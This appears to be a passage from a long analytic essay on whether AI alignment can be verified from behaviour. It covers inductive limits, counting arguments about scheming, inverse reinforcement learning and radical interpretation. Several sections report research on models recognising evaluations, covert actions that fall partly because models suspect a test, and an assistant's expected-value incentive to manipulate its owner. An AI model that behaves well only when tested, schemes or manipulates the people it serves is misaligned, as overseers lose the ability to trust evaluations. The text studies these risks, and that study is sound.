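*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is safe on every input. This undecidability result limits deduction from code that the checker can read in full, whereas Arvan's limit applies to inference from samples. The undecidability result leaves open the possibility of proving one particular system safe.

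A network also differs from an emerald that nobody has dug up yet because, as long as its weights stay fixed, they already contain whatever will make it lie after a certain date. Researchers can look for parts of the network that respond to dates, and they can tell the model that the date has come and see what it does. Arvan replies that evidence about a network's insides is also a sample. He denies that Anthropic "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts in it, since a part that seems to represent honesty in every text examined could represent something else in other texts. He is right that such a label rests on induction. But whether or not researchers find a suspicious mechanism, the result changes how likely it is that the model has one, and for most questions people have only evidence of that kind.

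### Bridges and bookkeepers

Anyone can add an exception to any rule, so if Arvan's argument works, it seems to undermine nearly every conclusion drawn from past behaviour. A bridge that has carried lorries for forty years may collapse on 1 January 2030, and a bookkeeper who has been honest for twenty years may be honest only until she has sole control of the accounts. Yet it would be odd to call people irrational for crossing the bridge or employing the bookkeeper.

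Arvan recommends policing because he accepts the comparison with people. But policing also depends on induction, because penalties protect people only if those who responded to them before continue to respond. If finite evidence could never support a conclusion about new situations, it couldn't support his recommendation either.

Arvan's defenders can argue that the cases differ in how much people already know. Engineers understand how steel corrodes, cracks under repeated loading and bends under too much weight, and none of these processes depends on the date. An employer knows a good deal about bookkeepers from decades of living among people. People know much less about what training does to a network, and a rule that scores well in training may be complicated in ways that nobody intended.

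This worry is reasonable, and it reduces the argument to the much more modest claim that researchers don't yet know enough about which rules training tends to produce. Unlike a proof of impossibility, this claim could be true of one generation of models but not the next, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

### From the number of rules to their probability

In his journal paper, Arvan goes further and concludes that misalignment will always be vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect. He reasons that vastly more misaligned rules than aligned ones fit the evidence.

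But a large number of possibilities need not have a large total probability. If the first misaligned rule has a probability of 0.5 per cent, the second 0.25 per cent, the third 0.125 per cent and so on for ever, their probabilities add up to 1 per cent. Inferring probabilities from the number of possibilities requires a further assumption, usually the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some.

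The same kind of reasoning appears in a well-known argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Proponents argue that very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and comparatively few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. Critics respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false.

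Networks trained on 992 examples of adding two numbers of up to four digits generalise to new pairs, even though most rules that fit the examples would not. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million rules get all 992 examples right. Almost all of these rules do no better than guessing on the other pairs. If a network were equally likely to learn any of them, we would expect it to memorise its examples and be unable to add.

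Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent rules that fit the training data but fail on new cases. They trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53 per cent on new cases, where guessing gives 50. Many of them had weights close to those of a good network. Ordinary training, without the extra term, did not produce these networks and reached 98.5 per cent on new cases.

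An older problem with the principle of indifference is that treating all possibilities alike has no definite meaning until someone says how the possibilities are produced. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in the nineteenth century with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, its corners on the circle, and a random straight line drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Applying the principle to a trained network therefore requires knowing how training selects among rules.

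One defence of counting comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has argued for a cautious version of the scheming argument. He thinks that before seeing any experiments, even a person who knew all about the paradoxes of indifference should have given memorisation a "hefty" probability, and should not have been very surprised if it had happened. On this view, counting gives a rough starting point that evidence can overturn, as it did for memorisation.

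Others propose counting settings of the weights instead of rules. This is an improvement, since Mingard and colleagues found that simple rules take up far more of the settings than complex ones do. But nobody has measured what share of a large language model's possible settings are safe, and training doesn't pick settings at random anyway.

A network that has merely memorised its examples fails on new ones, whereas a saferous model passes every new test for which E still holds. The good record of neural networks on held-out examples is therefore strong evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against saferous rules. We can't determine by counting how probable those rules are, but the success of deep learning hasn't ruled them out.

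### When a model can recognise a test

Whether a saferous rule is worth worrying about depends largely on E. A particular midnight in 2026 is an unlikely candidate, because nothing in training would lead a network to single out that moment. "This is a test" is a much likelier one. Human writing is full of tests and descriptions of tests, so a language model can easily learn the concept. Tests often have recognisable signs, such as tidy problems and invented company names. And a model that takes care when someone is grading it, and cuts corners otherwise, would score as well in training as one that always takes care.

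Arvan asserts, without giving figures, that language models know when people are testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect judgement gets 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat. Models have become much more capable since then, so Gemini's score probably understates what current ones can do.

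Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, through a set of written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. On tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the fall may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

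This is a far better reason to doubt test results than the existence of infinitely many rules. It concerns one simple rule, which experimental evidence suggests models partly follow and which leads to different behaviour where it matters.

It also suggests a remedy, since a model can't behave well only in tests if it can't tell which situations are tests. Testers can build tests from real tasks, remove any signs that they are tests, and then measure whether the model can still tell the two apart. This seems feasible for the office assistant, since a copy of a real drive looks much like the original. It is harder for the case in Arvan's third step, because nobody will give a model control of a working power grid as an experiment, and a capable model might recognise that a simulated one isn't real.

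### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

Tests can be informative without settling everything, and under suitable assumptions one can calculate how informative they are. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which actions an observer can rule out in a new environment after watching an agent in a familiar one. They assume the following:

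- The agent acts as if it had a causal model, a set of equations for how each thing depends on other things and on hidden factors. It need not literally contain such equations.
- It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is *grounded*, which means that its model correctly predicts the results of each of its possible actions in the familiar environment.
- The observer sees the situations, the actions and the utility that results, and the agent has tried every action often enough for the observer to estimate what each one does.

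The observer doesn't know which causal model the agent has, and usually many would fit. The observer can rule out an action if the same alternative beats it under every causal model that fits.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer for them? The table restates the example as numbers of patients out of 100 on each treatment.

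| Treatment | Did well, of the 40 with healthy blood pressure | Did well, of the 60 with unhealthy blood pressure | Could do well if all 100 took the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 to 80 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 to 100 |

The last column follows from the others. Forty patients already had healthy blood pressure, so the second drug doesn't change their results. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would do with healthy blood pressure. They may differ from the first 40 in some hidden way, such as how well they look after themselves, so anywhere from none to all of them could do well. That gives a range of 20 to 80 for A and 40 to 100 for B.

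B looks better because it helped 60 patients in all, while A helped 40. But with the second drug, B's advantage could be anything from 40 − 80 = −40 patients to 100 − 20 = +80. In Bellot and colleagues' units, the lowest possible advantage is −0.4 for B over A and −0.8 for A over B. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match the table exactly. In one, 80 patients would do well on B and 20 on A, while in the other, 80 would do well on A and 40 on B. The AI could have learned either model, and its behaviour so far would be the same.

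The result changes if the new condition was already common. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that A helped 45 of those 90 while B helped all of them. With the second drug, at least 90 patients would do well on B. At most 45 + 10 = 55 would do well on A, even if A helped all 10 patients whose results are unknown. The observer can therefore be sure that this agent won't choose A.

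The rarer a condition was in the familiar environment, the wider the range. If the condition never occurred there, the range covers the whole scale, so the observer can rule out nothing. Someone who has tested a model only while E holds is in this position. For an agent that meets these assumptions, Arvan is therefore right about entirely new conditions but wrong about those that tests have covered well.

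Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. But if we know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the range stays as wide as possible whatever the data. Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group, which is one definition of fairness. The agent's behaviour is always consistent with believing that the decision is fair, but never shows that the agent believes it is even close to fair.

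Real systems meet the assumptions only approximately, so Bellot and colleagues also relax them. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions), the two lowest values drop from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an AI whose learned goal only resembles the patients' measured health. If good measured health also counts as good by the AI's goal at least 90 per cent of the time, the values are −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the AI's goal relates to measured health, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observed behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do next. Someone testing for alignment can't assume a close relation, because the test is meant to find out whether the model's goal matches the intended one.

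## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

People who test an AI model try to infer its goals from what it does, and an AI assistant that watches people has to infer their goals in the same way. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes someone's policy and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, and the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

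Copying a person's behaviour is easier than inferring her reward function, which describes what she wants. An assistant that has seen the owner of a firm empty the recycle bin every Friday can do it for her. But if the firm buys a disk ten times the size, the assistant can't tell from the habit alone whether she would still empty the bin. If it knew that she does so only to save space, it could infer that she probably wouldn't. The reward function is therefore useful when circumstances change, which is also when inferences about it are weakest.

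### Two rooms

The most favourable case for inferring what a person wants is one in which she is perfectly rational and the observer has had unlimited time to watch her. In one such case, she stands in a hall with two doors. Going left gives her a reward of 1 and leads to room L. Going right gives her 0 and leads to room R. Both rooms then give her 0 forever. The rewards measure how much she wants something. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 to her if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Going left is worth 1 to her and going right is worth 0, so she goes left.

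A rival reward function gives 1 for going left, 9 for going right, and −1 for every step spent in room R. The penalties in R add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Going right is therefore worth 9 − 9 = 0, as before, and the same person with these wants would behave the same way.

Suppose a builder then rewires the right-hand door so that it leads to room L.

| | Left door | Right door, leading to R | Right door, rewired to lead to L |
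|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival reward function | 1 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 |

Under the true reward function, she should still go left. An assistant that had adopted the rival reward function would have predicted her behaviour perfectly until then, but it would now send her right for an expected reward of 9, and she would get 0.

There is a recipe for making such rivals. Choose any number h(*s*) for each place *s*, and write γ for the discount. The new reward for taking action *a* in place *s* is

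R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + h(*s*) − γ × (the average of h over the places that *a* may lead to).

In the example, h is −10 for room R and 0 everywhere else. The right-hand door gains −0.9 × (−10) = 9, and each step in R gains −10 + 9 = −1. The recipe works because the extra terms cancel along any path. The first step adds h(hall) and subtracts 0.9 × h(next place). The second step adds 0.9 × h(next place) back and subtracts a later term, and so on until only h(hall) is left. Every plan that starts in the hall gains the same amount, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

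The choices of a perfectly rational person reveal even less. If she always goes left, the observer learns that left is at least as good as right, but not by how much. A reward function that gives every option the same reward also fits, because then no choice is a mistake. The observer can learn more if her choices are a little random. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a person who usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often the worse it is. With a standard amount of noise, she chooses an option worth 1 more than its only alternative about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can calculate the difference of 1 from the 73 per cent.

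Cao and colleagues prove that, for a person like this, the recipe gives every reward function that fits her behaviour and no others. If a building has 100 rooms with four doors each, there are 400 rewards to find. Her choices give three independent numbers per room, because the four frequencies must add up to 100 per cent. That makes 300 numbers, so 100 remain unknown. These are the values of h, one for each room.

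### Watching in more than one building

In the two-room case, we can test the rival reward function by watching her after the builder has rewired the door. She still goes left, but the rival predicted that she would go right. We could also watch someone more impatient who wants the same things. With a discount of 0.5, the endless steps in R reduce the total by only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so going right is worth 8 under the rival reward function. If the impatient person also goes left, the rival is wrong.

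Cao and colleagues show that this works in general for their slightly noisy person. Behaviour under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant that is added everywhere and doesn't affect any choice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are different enough. Each environment has its own unknown number for each place, and requiring both sets of behaviour to come from the same reward function gives a system of linear equations. With *n* places there are 2*n* unknowns, and the reward function is identifiable up to that constant exactly when 2*n* − 1 of the equations are independent.

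The two-room building narrowly fails this test. It has three places, counting the hall, so it needs five independent equations, and the original and rewired versions together supply only four. These are enough to answer the question about room R, but they can't determine a fixed reward for being in the hall, because she would get it whichever door she took. To learn how much she likes the hall, an observer would have to see her choose whether to go back there.

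If the observer can design the environments, it can look for ones in which the remaining candidates would lead to different behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies such an observer, both with and without limits on the environments it may present. An office assistant would face tight limits, since the owner is unlikely to let it rearrange her business to see what she does.

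Behaviour doesn't reveal some wants, however many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment that includes something nobody's actions affect and that changes only according to its own past, such as the weather. Suppose there is a noisy road outside the office. The owner faces the same noise whatever she does, so her choices don't show how much she minds it. This doesn't matter while the noise is beyond anyone's control, but it does if she asks the assistant to find new premises.

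### New environments and wrong assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning always relies on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces her behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the consequences of the three most common models. In one, people always choose an optimal action. In the other two, choices are noisy in different ways, but better actions are more likely.

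They show that in familiar surroundings, if the person really chooses in one of the two noisy ways, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. The observer can therefore use any of these reward functions and do as well as it would with the true one. If she always chooses optimally, the observer can still learn which policies are best there, but usually not how the others compare.

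These guarantees hold only for the environment in which the observer watched her and the discount she had there. Skalse and Abate prove that even a very small change in the effects of actions is enough to remove them. Some of the reward functions that fit her old behaviour perfectly will rank the policies in the new environment in nearly opposite orders.

The two-room example shows how a small change can do so much damage. Suppose the right-hand door still leads to R, except that one time in a thousand it now leads to L. Nobody has ever seen her go through that door and arrive in L, so her behaviour puts no limit on how much she would gain from doing so. If it is worth 5,000 to her, it adds an average of 5 to the value of the right-hand door, which is enough to make that door the better choice. An observer could rule this out by assuming that nothing in the building matters to her thousands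 of times as much as the left-hand door does, which is sensible but can't be inferred from her behaviour.

A behavioural model can also be misspecified, or wrong. An observer might assume that a person's choices are noisy in a common way called Boltzmann rationality. If she actually errs in some other way, the observer will still identify the best actions as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. To recover the full ranking, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are. The model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

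None of the three models corrects for a wrong assumption about the discount. In an invented example, the owner skips a filing job, which saves her effort worth 2 today but causes her irritation worth 1 every day from tomorrow. Her daily discount factor is 0.5, so the future irritation counts as 1 in total, less than the effort she saves. An observer that wrongly assumes a factor of 0.9 counts each unit of daily irritation as 9 in total. It can explain her choice only by concluding that the irritation is at most 2/9, or about 0.22, a day. That estimate is too low by a factor of at least 4.5.

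Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the assumed discount is small enough to guarantee that the error in the reward function will be small. This is a problem because the usual models already have the form of the discount wrong. They assume that value falls by the same proportion with every step, whereas a large body of psychological research suggests that people discount the near future steeply and the distant future more gently.

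A person's mistakes about what her actions do are just as damaging to an observer's inferences. If the owner deletes a contract because she wrongly believes there is a backup, an observer that knows there is no backup but is unaware of her belief will infer that she didn't want the contract.

These limits concern worst-case guarantees, and inverse reinforcement learning can work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system at Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. It inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This is a favourable case, because the system applies what it learned to the same sort of roads and travellers know reasonably well where a road goes. Assuming in advance which features matter also helps.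 Rolland and colleagues show that the reward function becomes easier to identify if it must be a weighted sum of a few chosen features, because then only the weights are unknown. However, the observer will then miss any feature that was not chosen.

### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns her wants into actions. But people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks in systematic rather than random ways. The observer therefore has to infer both what the person wants and how well she pursues it.

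Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a *planner*. A planner is a rule that takes in any reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, bias and clumsiness. A planner *p* and a reward function R together explain a policy π if

*p*(R) = π.

For simplicity, they assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Further observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does. In the two-room case, a new environment could expose a false reward function, but here every candidate pair already matches her behaviour in every environment.

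Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Three of the resulting explanations are especially simple, and are easier to understand when applied to the owner of the firm, who keeps her contracts, deletes old installers, and once deleted a contract by mistake.

- She wants nothing. Her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero.
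- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function pays 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and her planner simply picks the action that pays most. Deleting the contract was what she wanted.
- She wants to avoid everything she does. Her reward function pays −1 for each action she takes and 0 for the others, and her planner reliably picks the worst action available.

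Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. No sensible person would believe any of them, but they predict her behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary explanation that she wants to keep her contracts and slipped once. They also have very different implications for how an assistant should act. Under the first, it doesn't matter what the assistant does with her files. Under the second, it should reproduce her mistakes, and under the third, it should do the opposite of whatever she does.

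Not knowing what a person wants limits how well even a cautious policy can be guaranteed to do. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy, judged by the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2017) showed that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to the problem of inferring what a person wants from her behaviour.

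Without some assumption about how rational a person is, her behaviour fits both a reward function and the same function with every sign reversed. Any policy chosen from behaviour alone could therefore have at least half the largest possible regret. Take the reward function R with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. Every policy is either at least M/2 below the best or at least M/2 above the worst. In the first case, its regret under R is at least M/2. In the second case, its regret is at least M/2 when the signs are reversed, because the worst policy becomes the best. For example, suppose that keeping a file is worth 1 to its owner, archiving it 0 and deleting it −1. The largest possible regret is 2, and archiving has a regret of 1 whether or not the signs are reversed.

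### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations would deal with an ordinary No Free Lunch result, but it does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the explanation on which the owner wants the opposite of everything she does is among the simplest, even though it sounds contrived, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, as in Solomonoff induction.

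Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can be used to compute it, by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair takes very little code beyond the policy itself. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy is just the policy's program with a short instruction added. So the degenerate pairs are within a few bits of the shortest length that any explanation could have.

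Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for the owner's whole policy is a million bits long and that a degenerate pair needs 100 bits more. No pair that explains her behaviour can be much shorter than a million bits, and a reasonable pair must also encode which of her actions were mistakes and how bad each one was. If that takes another 10,000 bits, a method that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit will favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^9,900.

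Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations are this much longer, and they give evidence for it but don't prove it. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's wants and biases would have to include how large such effects are for that person and why they differ. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A 1974 study found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If behaviour alone determined the reasonable explanation in some simple way, there should be less room for disagreement.

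The conjecture may be wrong, but even then the reasonable explanation could not be much simpler than the degenerate ones, which are already close to the minimum complexity. Human brains may contain something like goals and something like a planner, so that the shortest program for a person's behaviour has to describe both. Marking which part is which might then take very few bits, which would make the reasonable explanation about as simple as the degenerate ones.

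Another rival explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. It reverses the reasonable explanation twice, so that the owner wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner picks the actions that least achieve it. The two reversals cancel, leaving her behaviour the same. Describing the reversals adds only a few bits, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes between what she wants and its opposite.

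This failure differs from the ones that No Free Lunch theorems usually describe. In most uses of machine learning, a simple rule that predicts well is enough, even if another rule makes the same predictions. Here all the candidates agree about everything the owner will ever do, but the assistant needs to know what the owner wants.

### Possible ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result depends on the choice of programming language, just as Solomonoff induction's preference for green over grue does. They therefore restrict the result to languages that, like all ordinary programming languages, can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest of several numbers or reversing a sign.

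A stronger form of this objection would measure simplicity relative to everything the learner already has, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. Human writing contains many remarks about what people want and when they have made mistakes, so the reasonable explanation may be quite short for a learner that has read it. This is a good reply, but it relies on human judgements about wants and mistakes, which the owner's behaviour didn't contain. It may also do little to rule out the double reversal, because reversing a sign takes few bits in almost any language. If the ordinary explanation is three bits shorter, the odds in its favour are only eight to one.

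Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalising slow programs does little to rule out the explanation on which the owner wants exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer program can avoid working out her action again for every alternative it considers, and so run nearly as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated planners or only complicated reward functions doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair at least one of the two is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but other degenerate pairs can split the complexity in any proportion.

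Another suggestion is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. On this view, a person does the best she can with the computation available to her, perhaps in the conditions her ancestors lived in. This assumption would rule out many strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the approach is extremely hard to carry out and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

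An observer could also examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These opposite wants lead to the same action. But if Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad.

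This helps, because the theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because reading the code helps only if one knows that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. In practice, one would probably test Alice by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Most people would find the result convincing, but it would only be more behaviour, which a strange enough planner could also explain. People reject that planner because they already have firm views about what human minds are like.

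Finally, one could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. The theorem covers an observer that learns the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of behaviour, so learning them separately might avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two ways to do this. One starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit what people do. The other trains the planner on examples, which is possible if someone supplies tasks in which the person's reward function is known. With enough such tasks, the observer could measure how the person's choices differ from the best ones, then allow for the same differences in tasks where it doesn't know what she wants.

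Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning of this kind, with the behavioural model and the reward function learned in two separate steps. They found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. The approach is still promising. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. But both ideas still rely on assumptions about people. Starting from a nearly rational planner assumes that people mostly do what is good for them. Training on tasks with known rewards requires someone to say what people wanted in those tasks, and assumes that a person has the same biases with her files as with, say, small sums of money.

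Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption is about what counts as a person's real preference or as a mistake, and it can't be learned by observing her behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and failings, so they must share such assumptions, and a fairly small set might be enough for a machine to infer preferences.

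Wrong assumptions about how rational a person is could do harm, because an assistant can change the behaviour it learns from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an observer that assumes she is rational will conclude that she wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant may have a reason to manipulate its owner even if it assigns a low probability to the resulting preference being real. Suppose it can leave her alone, which is worth 1 to her, or talk her into craving something very easy to provide. It assigns a 2 per cent probability to the craving reflecting what she really wants, in which case satisfying it would be worth 100, and otherwise 0. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is more than 1, so the assistant manipulates her. A firmer assumption that preferences created by manipulation don't count would prevent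 this.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before computer scientists did. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. In an example Davidson gave later, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the handsome yawl. Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. You can't tell from the remark alone whether your companion misjudged the position of the mast or uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

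What a speaker says depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, much as what a person does depends on both a reward function and a planner. In both cases, an error in one can hide an error in the other. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, and should look for meanings that fit this assumption.

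David Lewis's 1974 paper of the same title is closer to the problem of wants. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that goes on in his brain, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis's problem therefore isn't a shortage of data. He proposes several constraints on an acceptable answer. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that they should be roughly the ones we would have had if we had lived Karl's life.

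These constraints rule out all three degenerate explanations of the firm owner's behaviour. The first two fail the test of good reasons, because she would have no reason to do anything if she wanted nothing, and would have reason not to act as she does if she wanted the opposite. The third, that she wants precisely what she does, passes that test because it makes her perfectly rational. But it fails the test of charity, since nobody with her history would have a special desire to delete one contract on one particular Tuesday. Charity therefore serves as a normative assumption.

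The philosophers differ from Armstrong and Mindermann about the status of that assumption. For Lewis, principles like charity are part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. He wrote that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different answers, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. On his view, the owner can't secretly want the reverse of everything she pursues, and anyone who said she did would be misusing the word "want". If he is right, the theorem gives no reason to doubt that we can know what other people want. It shows only that a learner without the concept of wanting can't work out what a person wants from a list of their actions alone.

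Charity is an attractive answer to the sceptic, but it is of limited use to an engineer because it rules out the absurd explanations and leaves many plausible ones. If the owner keeps putting off her tax return, she may care more about her evenings than about the penalty, or she may care about the penalty and be bad at starting dull jobs. The assistant should perhaps leave her alone in the first case and remind her in the second. Charity also depends on who applies it, because interpreters fill in the beliefs and desires they would have had themselves. The disagreements between Americans and Indians suggest that different interpreters would fill them in differently.

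### People who are still learning

A person may also act against her own interests because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. Somebody who has just subscribed to a film service will try comedies and westerns before discovering that she prefers thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer in this situation, where the viewer knows how much she enjoys each film but the observer sees only which films she picks.

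The first of two kinds of learner, a *no-regret* learner, may make any mistakes at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. This is a weak assumption, and from it the observer can recover only which action is best. To do so, the observer predicts that her favourite is whatever she picked last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds her own total loss by at most 1. In settings where her choices also change the situation she is in, the excess is at most the number of possible situations.

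An observer can't learn from behaviour alone how a person feels about alternatives she never chooses. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the first day. She would lose nothing by this whether thrillers were the only films she enjoyed or she enjoyed every kind equally. No method of inferring her preferences from these choices can do well in both cases, however long the observer watches. If no thrillers are left one evening, the observer won't know whether to suggest a comedy.

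The other kind of learner chooses noisily. She picks a genre more often the more she thinks she will enjoy it, and her estimates of her enjoyment gradually become accurate. Her less frequent choices now also provide information about her preferences. If she ends up choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, the gap in enjoyment between thrillers and comedies, on a standard scale of noise, is the natural logarithm of 60/30, or about 0.7. The gap between comedies and westerns is ln(30/10), or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who estimates these gaps by counting her choices will make smaller errors on average as the number of choices grows. If she learns at a typical rate, a hundred times as many choices cut the average error to roughly a tenth. The guarantee is much weaker for things she hardly ever chooses.

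As in the two-room case, noisy choices reveal more than near-perfect ones. But the noise has to be of the right kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the noise isn't a realistic picture of human limits, because a person could follow it exactly only if she estimated her own rewards perfectly. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer can always learn efficiently to match the pattern of a noisy learner's choices.

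When choices have later consequences, the observer recovers the total value of each action, including everything that follows from it, but not the separate rewards along the way. In the hall with two doors, both reward functions value left at 1 and right at 0. An observer that had learned those values perfectly would still not know which way to send the person after the builder rewired the door.

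## What ratings, words and text about people add

An observer can ask her whether she would use the rewired door, and she can compare two plans from descriptions before anything is rebuilt. Developers of language models collect such comparisons on a huge scale. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and use reinforcement learning to make the model produce more answers of the preferred kind. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The models also receive instructions from users. Before any of this, they learn from a vast amount of text, much of which is about people and what they want.

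### Turning comparisons into scores

People can't rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. The usual method gives each answer a score *r* and relates scores to choices by the Bradley-Terry formula:

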